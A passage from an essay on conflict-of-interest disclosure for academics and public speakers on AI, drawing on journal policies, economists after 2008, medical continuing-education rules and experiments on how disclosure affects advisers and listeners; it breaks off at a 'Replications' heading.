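Other journals have shorter rules. *Philosophy* asks authors to put a declaration of interests on the title page, which it may publish (Cambridge University Press, *Policy on prior publication*). The *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* requires authors to disclose potential conflicts, "financial or otherwise" (*Publication Ethics and Policies*). The instructions that *The Journal of Philosophy* gave authors in January 2026 covered word limits, file names and rude emails to editors, but not conflicts of interest.

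Anonymous review makes disclosure awkward, because a list of grants can reveal who wrote a paper. *Philosophy of Science* therefore shows declarations to editors but not to anonymous reviewers. The *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* tells authors not to disclose their funding until it has accepted the paper. The same rule would suit *The Journal of Philosophy*, which hides authors' names from its editors as well as its reviewers. That journal publishes about 30 papers a year, so its staff would need to collect only about 30 sets of declarations. But nobody could take the funding into account when deciding whether to accept a paper.

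An editor at *The Journal of Philosophy* replied under the Daily Nous post that the journal would consider the letter before reopening to new submissions, which it expected to do on 17 August. By 1 December, no headline in the journals section of Daily Nous reported that a journal had adopted disclosure rules because of the letter, though *The Journal of Philosophy* may have changed its rules without announcing it. Several headlines concerned AI in other ways, including one about a journal's decision to prohibit articles written by AI.

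A few months is a short time for an academic journal, and science journals were also slow to adopt conflict-of-interest policies. An article published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) cites a 2001 study in which only 16% of general science and medical journals had them.

### The tobacco strategy

O'Connor and Callender based their case on the history of the tobacco industry. By the mid-twentieth century it was clear that cigarettes caused lung cancer, but the industry influenced research in ways that protected its sales for decades. Fossil fuel, drug and sugar companies, among others, have used similar methods. Some of these methods break no academic rules, so researchers may not notice that they are helping an industry.

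One method is to pay for research on convenient questions. A soft drinks company can fund studies of how exercise improves health, and a social media company can fund studies of how users spread misinformation. The studies may be excellent, but if enough scientists work on these questions, fewer are left to study sugar and platform design.

Kumar describes another method, from O'Connor and James Weatherall's book *The Misinformation Age*. Data are noisy, so some honest studies of a harmful product will find no harm. Suppose that 20 laboratories each run a study with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. About four of them will miss it. A company that publicises those four studies and funds the same laboratories to do more of them can mislead the public without anyone falsifying a result. This resembles what Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues called the "industrial selection" of scientists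 whose work suits industry.

Kumar thinks the worry about funding applies to philosophy too, even though philosophers rarely produce data and a valid argument stays valid whoever paid for it. A philosopher with a grant from an AI company may give weak objections plenty of space and dismiss strong ones in a sentence, or neglect some questions. Companies might fund work on whether life without jobs could still be meaningful, or on dangers such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. They also fund research on existential risk from AI, and Kumar suggests this may also serve their interests.

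None of this requires insincerity. One commenter, Marc Champagne, joked that many people would rush to write apologetics for AI for free.

O'Connor and Callender wrote that the fear of industry capturing AI ethics "may or may not be right", and they did not claim to have shown such capture in philosophy. Their post gives no count of philosophers with company ties, and earlier counts in AI research covered computer scientists.

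Their remedy also addresses only part of the problem. A declaration shows who funded a particular paper, but the tobacco strategy works partly by directing money to other subjects, so that some papers are never written. No single declaration can reveal that, though somebody could detect it by comparing the subjects of funded and unfunded papers across a few thousand declarations. This may be the best argument for requiring declarations even from authors whose grants look harmless.

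### Whether AI ethics already leans against industry

Kumar supports disclosure but thinks the letter focuses on the smaller problem. He says the vast majority of work in AI ethics is negative about AI. Philosophers have written at length about biased algorithms, surveillance, manipulation, the loss of skills and harm to the environment. Citing the philosopher Peter Königs, he argues that an article about AI has a much better chance of being published if it criticises the technology, and that grants also go to people who can point to ethical problems. On this view, a career that depends on finding faults in AI also creates a conflict of interest.

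He adds some less lofty motives. Chatbots have forced academics to redesign their courses, and may make their expertise less valuable and lower their status. He repeats the psychologist Paul Bloom's comparison that asking academics about AI is like asking taxi drivers about Uber. He concludes that a few enthusiasts with industry money "hardly skew the literature".

Callender answered that a small minority can have a large effect even if Kumar is right about the proportions. Public and non-profit sources provided most of the money for the research that linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco strategy still worked. In the climate debate, the physicist Fred Singer and a handful of others had great influence. Industry-funded reports also turn up in Congress, local commissions and the media, where even a few can have a disproportionate effect. Kumar replied that he had been responding to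 the idea that industry was flooding the field with papers. He still thought that professional and social incentives distorted philosophy more, and in the opposite direction.

Neither Kumar nor Callender measured anything. Kumar lists critical topics but doesn't count papers, and he acknowledges that a critical literature might simply be correct. For public talks, Callender's point matters more. If 95 of 100 papers criticised AI companies, a broadcaster looking for a debate would probably still invite one critic and one defender, and the audience would see an even split. The same thing can happen with other funders. A small group of philosophers funded by a foundation worried about human extinction could appear on just as many panels.

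Kumar's point about careers is harder to act on than he suggests. Nearly every academic wants to publish and get promoted, so an audience would learn nothing about a particular speaker from hearing that interest declared. A contract with OpenAI or a grant from a campaign group is more useful to disclose because only some speakers have one.

Kumar's argument for treating funders equally is stronger. His example is the Mellon Foundation, a dominant funder of the humanities in the United States, which decided in 2020 to put social justice first in all its grants. Citing a report in *The Atlantic*, he says that academics have twisted their research to fit that priority. The letter does recommend disclosure for all externally funded research, and O'Connor and Callender's post names Mellon, Templeton and Open Philanthropy among the private funders that philosophy never made rules for. Kumar discloses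 at the end of his own essay that the John Templeton Foundation supported it. He also says that he has taken no money from AI companies and would owe readers a disclosure if that changed.

### Travel, beliefs and what might follow disclosure

In the discussion under O'Connor and Callender's post, Lin asked whether it counts as a tie if an AI conference pays only a speaker's travel expenses. He doubted that he could work out who had sponsored all his trips over 20 years. He also asked whether it would matter if the sponsor were someone like Elon Musk, given that almost everything Lin had written about Musk was critical.

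O'Connor replied that typical policies do cover travel, and that professors in California must report it. Lin disagreed. As he understood the state's rules, most professors don't have to report a trip unless it is part of a research grant, and he noted that *Science* and *Nature* don't mention travel in their policies. Policies evidently differ, since the European science editors' form includes a question about it. Callender recalled the trips to the Bahamas and Paris that drug companies used to give doctors. He saw no clear line, but said that lavish AI ethics conferences in Hawaii, closed to anyone who had ever advocated regulation, would raise concerns.

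The question is easier for a public talk, because the speaker usually knows who paid for the trip. The audience will assume the host paid. If a sponsor did, the speaker can say so in a sentence. A critic of Musk whose trip Musk had paid for would lose nothing by disclosing it.

Lin also asked where disclosure should stop. Religious and political commitments can bias research too, and *Science* asks about personal beliefs where they bear on a paper's topic. Someone could use the same reasoning to demand an author's voting record. O'Connor thought industry was different, because companies often get involved in research to protect a dangerous product. Lin answered that one could say much the same of some churches and parties. An earlier Daily Nous post, *Philosophical Conflicts of Interest*, rejected calls for personal disclosures as impractical and, on balance, undesirable. It suggested instead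 that authors police themselves by initially assuming that a thesis is false if its truth would benefit them.

Lecturers on AI risk reveal some of their beliefs in the lecture itself. If a speaker predicts human extinction, listeners can tell without a disclosure form that the speaker is worried. But they may not know whether the speaker holds an unpaid post in an organisation that campaigns on the subject. A host can ask about such posts without asking how the speaker votes.

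Daniel Greco, a philosopher who does contract work for an AI company, had no objection to disclosure. He asked what would come next, because O'Connor and Callender had called it a first step, and their examples from other fields included journals that refused to review tobacco-funded papers. Callender said they were asking only for transparency, though he thought cutting ties could be justified in special cases such as public health and tobacco. Some policies fall between disclosure and cutting ties. The University of California, for example, can accept tobacco money, but doing so triggers a special review.

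Kumar pressed the point by asking why anyone should stop at disclosure if AI companies are as harmful as tobacco companies. Callender's later reply to him discussed the influence of funded minorities instead. Kumar also fears that declarations could become a list of people to shun, and he quotes the letter's statement, in its final paragraph, that journals "may wish to do more than require disclosure". The fear is understandable, but it is an argument against punishing people for their ties, and a journal can rule out such punishment in its disclosure policy.

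### Financial economists after the 2008 crisis

Economists had neglected the subject for even longer. The American Economic Association (AEA), founded in 1885, still had no code of ethics during the 2008 financial crisis. *Inside Job*, an Oscar-winning documentary about the crisis, then showed that prominent academics had earned large sums from the financial industry while advising the public on how to regulate it.

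Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein (2012), in *Dangerous interconnectedness*, checked how often 19 well-known academic economists mentioned their ties. The economists came from two groups that had proposed financial reforms, the Squam Lake Working Group and a task force associated with the Pew Charitable Trusts. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein looked for ties in CVs and media archives, then read a sample of each economist's academic papers, opinion pieces, interviews and testimony from 2005 to 2009.

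Fifteen of the 19 economists had worked in some capacity for private financial institutions, and eight had worked for two or more. Three had co-founded financial firms and nine sat on boards. The true figures are probably higher, because a consultancy can't be counted if neither the economist nor the firm mentions it.

Thirteen of the 15 never mentioned a financial firm in the academic papers the study covered. Eleven of the 15 had also written for the media, given interviews or testified, and eight of those never mentioned a tie there either. The study's figures for these 11 add up to 140 media pieces and testimonies, 21 of which disclosed a tie. One economist, who had co-founded a firm, accounted for 16 of the 21.

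The study did not assess whether each piece was relevant to the author's firm, so some of the omissions may have been harmless. Newspapers may also have shortened some authors' descriptions. Still, these economists mostly wrote about finance, and a reader of an article on bank regulation would want to know that its author sat on a bank's board. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein also cite a Reuters investigation of 96 testimonies that academics gave to two congressional committees between late 2008 and early 2010. In almost a third, they failed to disclose their financial ties.

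Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein say their sample is far too small to show whether the ties affected what the economists recommended. They scored each person's proposals on an index of how strictly the proposals would regulate finance. The Squam Lake group scored 28% and the task force 32%, compared with 92% for SAFER, a group of more left-wing economists. SAFER's high score is to be expected, because its proposals helped to define the index, and Epstein coordinates the group, as they disclose in a footnote. The three economists for whom they found no ties scored between 28% and 32%, about the same as most of their colleagues. They suggest that shared training and ideology may also explain the similar views.

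Publicity seems to have improved disclosure quickly, if unevenly. Between January and April 2011, ten of the 19 economists had lists of their ties on their academic web pages. J.P. Loo, a commenter on the philosophers' letter, proposed such a personal register and knew of no discipline that had one. Disclosure in the economists' articles improved less. The average rate in academic papers was 28%, but would have been 3% without one joint paper by the Squam Lake group.

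That paper, about money market funds, listed the kinds of firm its authors worked with and referred readers to their websites for details. It also said that one member, Ken French, had taken no part in the discussions because he was involved with a firm that sponsored such a fund. The group had therefore disclosed its members' ties and managed the most serious one without anybody having to leave.

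### Rules for opinion pieces, broadcasts and speeches

The AEA set up a task force after 300 economists signed a letter asking for a code of conduct, and AEA (2012) announced new disclosure principles that January. The current version, AEA's *Disclosure Policy*, requires authors in AEA journals to name every interested party that has given them at least $10,000 in the past three years, including in-kind support such as access to data. Authors must also disclose paid and unpaid positions on the boards of relevant organisations, the ties of partners and close relatives, and whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before it was circulated.

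Several of these details would be useful for talks on AI risk. The AEA counts anyone with a "financial, ideological, or political stake" in the article as an interested party, so the term covers both a foundation that fears superintelligence and a company that is trying to build it. Under the threshold, Lin would not have to look up most of his old plane tickets. Speakers who answered the question about review would disclose whether a sponsor had seen a video's script. Another commenter on the philosophers' letter asked what to do about researchers who have signed non-disclosure agreements with companies. The AEA says authors should state that such an obligation exists and reveal as much as it permits.

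The AEA also urges, but does not require, economists to apply the principles in opinion pieces, newspaper columns, radio and television commentary, and testimony to legislative committees. An author who hides a tie from an AEA journal may lose an acceptance, and the association's executive committee can consider the case, but the policy sets out no penalty for hiding a tie on television. The list doesn't mention lectures. The Western Economic Association International, a regional body, includes conference presentations in its own *Disclosure Policy*, but it also only urges economists to follow the principles there.

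Other rules apply directly to speakers. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein quote the American Sociological Association's 1999 code, under which sociologists disclose relevant funding and relationships "in public speeches and writing". They also quote a 2009 Columbia University policy that required researchers to disclose outside financial interests related to their research, even unfunded research, in publications, talks and other presentations. Most of the university policies they read covered only conflicts between a professor's outside work and the university.

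Columbia's policy helps hosts in other cities, because the speaker's duty to disclose applies wherever the talk is held. A university also has more power over its professors than a learned society has over its members. But like the American rule on research contracts, Columbia's policy covers presentations of research, so it may miss popular lectures, which the sociologists' wording covers more clearly.

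Some fields are still revising their rules. Shi, managing editor of the website ProMarket, interviewed two professors who had helped update the Academic Society for Competition Law's 2018 disclosure policy. Concern about industry's influence on research in that field was growing at the time.

### Experts in the press

Journalists often find scientists through the Science Media Centre, a British press office that collects experts' comments on news stories and runs briefings. Under its *register of interests policy*, the centre asks all experts to declare their interests before they give a quote or take part in a briefing. An interest does not disqualify anyone, and the guidance says that declaring one "does not necessarily mean there is a conflict". That may make scientists more willing to declare their interests, since they don't first have to decide whether they are biased.

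An example from 2023 shows why this matters for AI. When the British government published a discussion paper on the risks of the most advanced AI systems, Stuart Armstrong, co-founder and chief researcher of the company Aligned AI, was among those who commented. According to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, he noted the paper's claim that such AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity, then said that his start-up had made substantial progress on the problem. He was open about the connection and probably knew more about the problem than most people. But if a newspaper had quoted only his remarks about the danger and called him an AI researcher, readers would not have learned that his company was working on a solution.

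The centre asks the same of people who play down the danger. In the centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at Sheffield, said there was no existential threat from AI "or any evidence for one". A journalist can learn less about possible ties from a job title like his than from Armstrong's, so a declaration is more useful in his case, even if it only confirms that he has nothing to declare.

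The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, publishes a statement of each author's ties with its articles instead of leaving disclosure to journalists. When authors have no ties, the standard statement says that they don't work for, advise, own shares in or receive funding from any organisation that would benefit from the article. Michael Wooldridge's biography on the Royal Institution's website had no such statement.

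The word "benefit" is difficult to apply to AI risk, though. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) presented five experts' views to readers of The Conversation. An AI company might benefit from either answer, so an author with a company grant could struggle to say whether a particular article would benefit the funder. The AEA's test is easier to apply because it depends only on whether the funder has a stake in the subject, which authors can determine before they start writing.

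## How medicine reviews talks and speakers' ties

American continuing medical education has the most developed system for vetting talks. Doctors take courses throughout their careers, partly to keep their licences and certifications. The Accreditation Council for Continuing Medical Education (ACCME) sets the rules for accredited courses and accredits hospitals, medical schools, professional societies and other organisers. Organisers must disclose speakers' ties, bar some people from speaking, and take steps to stop others from favouring a company. In 2025, 1,518 accredited organisations ran 242,511 activities, including lectures, online courses and regular hospital meetings (ACCME, 2026).

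### The rules, step by step

ACCME's *Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020) bar "ineligible companies" from running accredited education, alone or with a partner. These are companies whose main business is making, marketing, selling or distributing healthcare products used by or on patients. They include drug and device manufacturers, but not hospitals or publishers.

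Suppose a hospital is planning a lecture on blood pressure drugs. It first asks everyone who could influence the content, including the speaker, planners, staff and reviewers, to report all their financial relationships with ineligible companies over the previous 24 months. They must report ties of any amount, even those they think irrelevant. Individual shares count, but diversified mutual funds don't. A research grant counts even if the money went to the researcher's university. According to the sample form in ACCME's *Toolkit for the Standards for Integrity and Independence in Accredited Continuing Education* (2020), the organiser must disqualify anyone who refuses to answer.

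The hospital then excludes owners and employees of ineligible companies. ACCME's *Standard 3* treats anyone with shares in a privately held company as an owner, but not people with stock options or shares in a publicly traded company. The rule can therefore exclude academics. At the University of Utah, it mostly affects faculty who founded or part-own a biotech company, according to the university's *Employees or Owners of Ineligible Companies*.

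Company employees can take part in three situations:

- The subject has nothing to do with their employer's business or products.
- They cover only basic science or research methods, and make no recommendations about patients' care. ACCME's *Examples of Compliance and Noncompliance Previously Published* (2020) describes a drug company employee who teaches scientists about drug discovery.
- They are technicians who show how to use a medical device safely, without recommending whether or when to use it.

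For everyone else, the hospital decides which ties are relevant to the lecture and can't leave that decision to the person who has them. It must then "mitigate" each relevant tie by taking steps to stop it from biasing the content. A planner might let others choose the topic and speakers. For a speaker, the toolkit suggests ending the relationship, having someone without relevant ties review the content, or having the speaker attest that the recommendations are based on evidence and free of commercial bias. The hospital must do this before the person starts work, so listening for bias during the lecture isn't enough.

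Some of these options are much stronger than others. A reviewer who uses ACCME's template checks whether the recommendations follow from current evidence, whether the talk gives a fair view of the alternatives, and whether it identifies topics with little evidence. Speakers who sign an attestation judge their own work. Audience members who hear that the hospital has mitigated a speaker's tie can't tell which option it used.

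Before the lecture begins, the hospital must tell the audience who has a relevant tie, which company it is with, what kind of tie it is, and that the hospital has mitigated it. If no one has a relevant tie, the hospital must say so. It doesn't have to disclose amounts, because ACCME reasons that a payment of any size gives the recipient an incentive to keep the relationship going.

The hospital may accept a company's money under a written agreement, but it has to make all the decisions about the event. The company can't pay the speaker directly. Nobody may market products in the room for 30 minutes before or after the lecture, and the slides can't carry company logos. Speakers can't promote their own products. Under these rules, Microsoft could have sponsored the AI for Good summit, but it could not have had a showcase on the main stage just before a keynote.

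Even so, companies spend a lot on supporting this education and on advertising and exhibiting alongside it. ACCME reports that they directly supported only 7.3% of activities in 2025, but those activities accounted for 23% of physicians' attendances. Organisers also earned about $847 million from advertising and exhibitions, slightly more than the $842 million they received in direct support.

### How ACCME enforces the rules

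ACCME can act against organisers but not against speakers. Members of the public can complain about an accredited organiser, but ACCME says in *Register a Complaint* that it can't pursue anonymous complaints. Under ACCME's *Policy Regarding Inquiries and Allegations of Noncompliance* (2021), the organiser has 21 days to supply the information ACCME asks for. If the complaint is about content, this includes unaltered slides, handouts and any recordings. If ACCME thinks the content needs independent assessment, it sends the material to at least two clinicians who know the subject and have no unresolved conflicts of interest.

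If ACCME finds that a course's content was invalid or biased, the organiser must send corrective information to the people who took it. ACCME can also have the organiser tell them not to rely on what they heard. Public talks rarely have a similar process for correcting errors or bias.

ACCME can also put an organiser on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Under an earlier version of the standards, the University of Louisville's programme went on probation after its checks missed one industry employee who taught at a conference, according to UofL News' *UofL Continuing Medical Education & Professional Development program returns to full accreditation*. The university added checks and regained full accreditation.

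Such penalties are rare. Of the 150 organisations that ACCME itself decided on in 2025, 1% went on probation or lost their accreditation. About 33 others received accreditation but had to show in a report that they had fixed a problem. The most common reason for both outcomes was trouble handling speakers' ties to industry. ACCME publishes changes in accreditation status but keeps most of its findings confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether few organisers break the rules or ACCME misses many who do.

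### Disclosure slides at two European conferences

Martin and Hunt (2021), in *Assessment of Comprehensibility of Industry Conflicts of Interest and Disclosures*, timed the disclosure slides in 240 talks at a 2019 multiple sclerosis conference in Stockholm. They counted a slide as readable if someone reading at average speed could finish it before it disappeared.

| Companies the speaker declared | Talks | Average time on screen | Readable slides |
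|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 6.0 seconds | 21 (37%) |
| 1 to 9 | 160 | 4.7 seconds | 18 (11%) |
| 10 or more | 23 | 2.9 seconds | 0 |

In the last group, the audience would have had to read about 40 words a second, more than ten times the average reading speed. Speakers with many ties may have been trying to hide them, but the correlation between ties and display time was fairly weak. Most speakers with nothing to declare also moved on too quickly, so many of them probably saw the slide as a formality.

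Faggion (2026), in *Transparency and conflicts of interest disclosure at an international periodontology conference*, examined recordings of 160 speakers at a European meeting on gum disease in May 2025. Of these, 79 made no statement about conflicts of interest, 49 said they had none and 32 declared at least one possible conflict. The median disclosure lasted seven seconds. Only six of the 163 invited presenters mentioned any ties on the conference website, where people could have had more time to read about them. One biography referred vaguely to "funding from industry partners". The dental industry sponsored 30 of the 74 main lectures.

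Both meetings took place in Europe, so these results don't measure compliance with ACCME's rules. But they show that requiring speakers to display a disclosure slide achieves little if nobody checks that the audience can read it. Organisers of AI lectures could avoid the problem by printing speakers' ties in the programme and having the chair read them aloud.

### Checking speakers against Open Payments

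In the United States, researchers can compare what doctors disclose with what companies report paying them. A 2010 law requires makers of drugs and medical devices to report payments to doctors and teaching hospitals, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a government agency, publishes them in a register called Open Payments. The 2025 register has 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion, according to CMS. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* attributes $9.50 billion of this to research. For 2026, CMS's *Data Collection* gives a reporting threshold of $13.82 for a single payment, or $138.13 for a year's total, so the register can include a single meal.

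Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2026), in *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations*, used the register to check talks at an American surgical society's 2023 and 2024 meetings. Of the 683 authors they could check, 165 had received more than $10,000 from industry in the previous two years, with a median of $37,500 and a maximum of more than $1.35 million. Only about half of the 165 disclosed any tie in the presentation, and almost half of those who did left out at least one company that had paid them.

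Not all of the missing disclosures broke the rules. ACCME requires organisers to tell audiences only about relevant ties, whereas Chhabra and colleagues counted all industry payments, whatever the talk was about. They also counted the statement "no relevant disclosures" as a failure to disclose, because they think the audience should decide what is relevant. They want speakers to disclose amounts, since a surgeon who received $500 and one who received $500,000 can currently show identical disclosure slides. They suggest treating anyone who earns more than about $161,000 a year from one company as its employee.

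The register has faults too. One of the three researchers, Madan, found payments under his name that probably belonged to a namesake. Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual Meeting*, checked 1,380 authors at an orthopaedic conference and found that 35% had declared ties that the register lacked. The figure isn't evidence of concealment, since the surgeons had disclosed these ties, and some may have been with companies that the law doesn't cover. Han (2026), in *Distribution of industry-sponsored research payments to US physician principal investigators*, points out that for research grants, companies don't have to separate a doctor's own pay from the cost of the study.

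A register can also show patterns that no single disclosure would. *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting* (Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky, 2025) cites an analysis of an earlier meeting, which found that one maker of surgical robots had paid speakers nearly $2 million. Each speaker might have disclosed a modest consultancy without anyone noticing how much of the programme involved the same company.

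They also cite evidence that pressure from a society can work. After one society began educating and monitoring speakers, disclosures tripled between 2011 and 2013, and the bias audiences perceived in talks fell by 65% between 2010 and 2013. Audiences may have perceived less bias because the talks became less biased or because the disclosures reassured them.

AI companies don't have to report payments to academics in a register like Open Payments. If they did, the philosopher Patrick Lin could look up who had paid for his trips. For now, a host that wants to check a speaker's declaration has to search scattered public records. Even with Open Payments, Chhabra and colleagues found checking so laborious that they don't recommend it to medical societies.

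### Applying the standards to two lectures on AI risk

ACCME's rules don't cover most AI companies, because they don't mainly sell healthcare products. ACCME even lists software developers among the organisations it may accredit. Applying the rules to a talk on AI risk would mean replacing "ineligible company" with "AI company", and "recommendations about patients' care" with "advice on using or regulating AI".

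Applied to AI, the rules would bar a safety researcher at an AI company from lecturing on whether people could lose control of AI systems and what governments should do about it. The subject is closely related to the employer's business, so the talk would be barred even if the researcher planned to criticise the company. For the same reason, Demis Hassabis could not have given the opening lecture of the Royal Society's series, though DeepMind could still have helped to pay for it.

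The researcher could give a narrower talk on how scientists test whether a model is deceiving them, and leave the advice to a speaker without ties. That talk would fit the exception for research methods as long as it didn't assess the company's own products. Claiming that the company's latest chatbot had passed every safety test would be more like a drug company's employee presenting evidence that its pill works.

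A professor whose laboratory has a current grant from the same company could still give the original lecture, but would have to report the grant. If the host chose peer review, a specialist without relevant ties would read the slides and might ask for evidence that companies' voluntary tests are adequate, or for a fair account of the case for binding rules. The host would then tell the audience about the grant. If the host accepted an attestation instead, the lecture might not change, and the rules' only effect would be to disclose the grant to the audience.

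| Speaker | Talk | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-company employee | Loss of control and what governments should do | Barred |
| AI-company employee | Methods of testing models, with no advice | Allowed after mitigation, with the employer named |
| AI-company employee | How to use a product's privacy settings, with no advice on whether to use it | Allowed after mitigation, with the employer named |
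| Professor with a current company grant | Loss of control and what governments should do | Altered after peer review, or only labelled after an attestation |
| Professor whose company grant ended three years ago | The same | No restriction or label |
| Professor with a grant from a philanthropy worried about AI | The same | No restriction or label |

The last row shows a serious weakness in copying medicine's rules. They target companies that sell products, so they would miss most funding from AI safety groups. A host could fix this by adopting the economists' test, which also covers ideological and political stakes. But the ban on employees would also apply to the staff of campaign groups, and a public debate about AI laws needs to include people who campaign for and against them. It would make more sense to let employees of both companies and campaign groups speak, with their ties clearly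 disclosed and an independent speaker to respond.

The rules on shares would also produce odd results. A former employee with a few shares in a private AI company would count as an owner and could not speak, while one with valuable stock options could. Whether Paul Christiano could have given the Hinton Lectures might therefore depend on whether he still had shares in OpenAI, and in what form. His board seat is harder to classify because ACCME lists board membership among the ties people should disclose, but describes owners and employees as people with a legal duty to act in the company's interests. His seat is also on the board of the charity that controls the company.

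### The case for independent review of AI talks

The part of ACCME's system most worth borrowing is peer review by someone with no stake in the talk. A host could collect declarations from all its speakers and send the slides of those with relevant ties to a specialist. Reviewing every talk would be better, since speakers without ties make mistakes too.

Such a reviewer could have caught Abeba Birhane's inflated figure for data centres' energy use and the missing word "extinction" in the statement SciShow quoted. Both corrections would have taken minutes and required no position on AI risk. The hosts' own staff could also have made them, but a host may want to please its sponsors, as Birhane suspected at AI for Good.

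The evidence that review would make talks less biased is much weaker, because the conference studies measured disclosure and none compared reviewed talks with unreviewed ones. A sensible first step would be for a few institutions to try review and publish what the reviewers changed.

One objection is that AI has no accreditor. ACCME has power because many doctors need credits, and an organiser that loses its accreditation can no longer offer them through ACCME's system. People don't attend Royal Institution lectures for credits. Review of AI talks would therefore have to be voluntary, unless funders made it a condition of their grants, and the hosts who most needed it might refuse. But a host could still send slides to a reviewer without an accreditor, and it could start with ACCME's free template.

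A harder objection is that there are no settled facts about future risks. A reviewer can't check, for example, whether AI will escape human control in the 2030s. Medicine has a partial answer, because doctors also discuss treatments that nobody has tested properly. ACCME suggests labelling such topics clearly, inviting speakers with a range of opinions, and teaching the merits and limits of an approach instead of how to use it. A reviewer of an AI talk could similarly ask whether the speaker presents a forecast as a forecast, explains its basis, and mentions that other experts disagree.

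But ACCME also forbids organisers to promote practices that lack adequate evidence, and this rule would not work for AI policy. Doctors can usually fall back on an established treatment, but governments have no equivalent, because leaving AI companies alone is also a policy with uncertain results. Applied strictly, the rule would stop speakers from recommending for or against a ban on superintelligence. Reviewers should let speakers recommend what they like, as long as the audience can tell opinion from evidence.

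Some academics would see any review as a threat to their freedom, although ACCME's rules let speakers give the same talk elsewhere if it carries no continuing education credit. That option would protect speakers less if every major science institution used the same panel, because a few reviewers could then keep an unpopular view out of most important venues. It would be safer for each host to choose its own reviewers and give them no veto. If a speaker rejected a correction, the host could publish the reviewer's note and the speaker's reply beside the recording.

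Delay matters less for planned lectures. A reviewer could probably read the slides for an hour's talk in an afternoon, and the ITU and the BBC each had at least a week to consult a reviewer. Review would be impractical for a television interview about something that happened that morning, or for questions from the audience, but the host can still disclose the speaker's ties.

Reviewers may have ties too, as did most of the computer science professors whose careers Abdalla and Abdalla could trace. But counting only ties from the past 24 months would exclude old internships and grants. Hosts could also look for reviewers outside computer science, since a statistician can check a graph and an energy economist can check a claim about data centres. For questions that only AI specialists can judge, a host could use two reviewers with opposite ties, such as one funded by a company and one by a safety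 philanthropy. ACCME doesn't name its reviewers, which protects them from pressure but keeps outsiders from checking their independence. A host could withhold the names and still publish the reviewers' ties.

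## Experiments on what disclosure does to speakers and audiences

Disclosure takes little effort and excludes nobody, so a host that takes only one step to address speakers' conflicts of interest will probably choose it. Psychologists and economists have tested how disclosure affects advice. In their best-known experiment, advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more when the listener knew about the conflict, and listeners' guesses became less accurate. Later experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on who discloses the conflict, what norms the adviser follows, and whether the listener can hear from anyone else.

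### The coin-jar experiment

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to estimate the value of the coins in six jars. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the details. Each of the 147 students played either an adviser or a listener. Advisers examined every jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Listeners read an adviser's written suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess.

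Listeners got an adviser's suggestion and guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more when the listener guessed accurately, and the listener read this in a note. Other advisers earned more, up to $5.50, when the listener guessed too high. Half of the listeners with these advisers weren't told about the conflict. The other half read in a note, in large bold type under the suggestion, that the adviser's pay depended on how high the guess was.

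| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Listener's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Listener's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
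| Listener's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

With disclosure, the average suggestion from advisers with a conflict of interest rose by $4.00. Listeners were warier, but their guesses fell only $2.47 further below the suggestions, which was not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

The evidence about advisers is stronger than the evidence about listeners. The increases in exaggeration and in listeners' errors were statistically significant. The extra discounting (p = 0.11) and the rise in listeners' guesses (p = 0.19) were not, and the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold. Accuracy was also hard to measure because most students undervalued the jars, so exaggeration could push a guess towards the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off than without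 it. Cain therefore also measured errors against what unconflicted advisers privately thought the jars were worth, and disclosure still made listeners less accurate.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, avoided this problem by using house prices, which participants judged more accurately. The 261 participants estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $31,000 more than they privately believed, and those with a disclosed conflict about $52,000 more. This time listeners discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, by about $26,000 instead of $11,000, but they still earned over a third less than listeners who weren't told of the conflict.

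### Moral licensing and insufficient discounting

Cain and his co-authors offer two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. One is moral licensing, in which people feel freer to mislead an audience they have warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports follow-up experiments on both. Participants judged biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first, which supports moral licensing. The evidence on strategic exaggeration was mixed. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased, but a smaller group toned it down because they expected listeners to dismiss an obvious exaggeration.

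Listeners discounted too little partly because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number they have just heard. In an experiment described in Cain's dissertation, 112 students saw a suggested answer before responding to questions such as how many people lived in the United States. For that question, the suggestion was either 422 million or 141 million, and the true figure was 281 million. Some students read that the suggestion came from a person trying to make them answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

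Listeners also have to know how large a correction to make. In the coin-jar experiment, suggestions from advisers with a disclosed conflict were about $6 too high on average, but nothing in the note indicated this. An AI company employee's estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe is even harder to correct, because the employee's interests could raise or lower it.

### Replications

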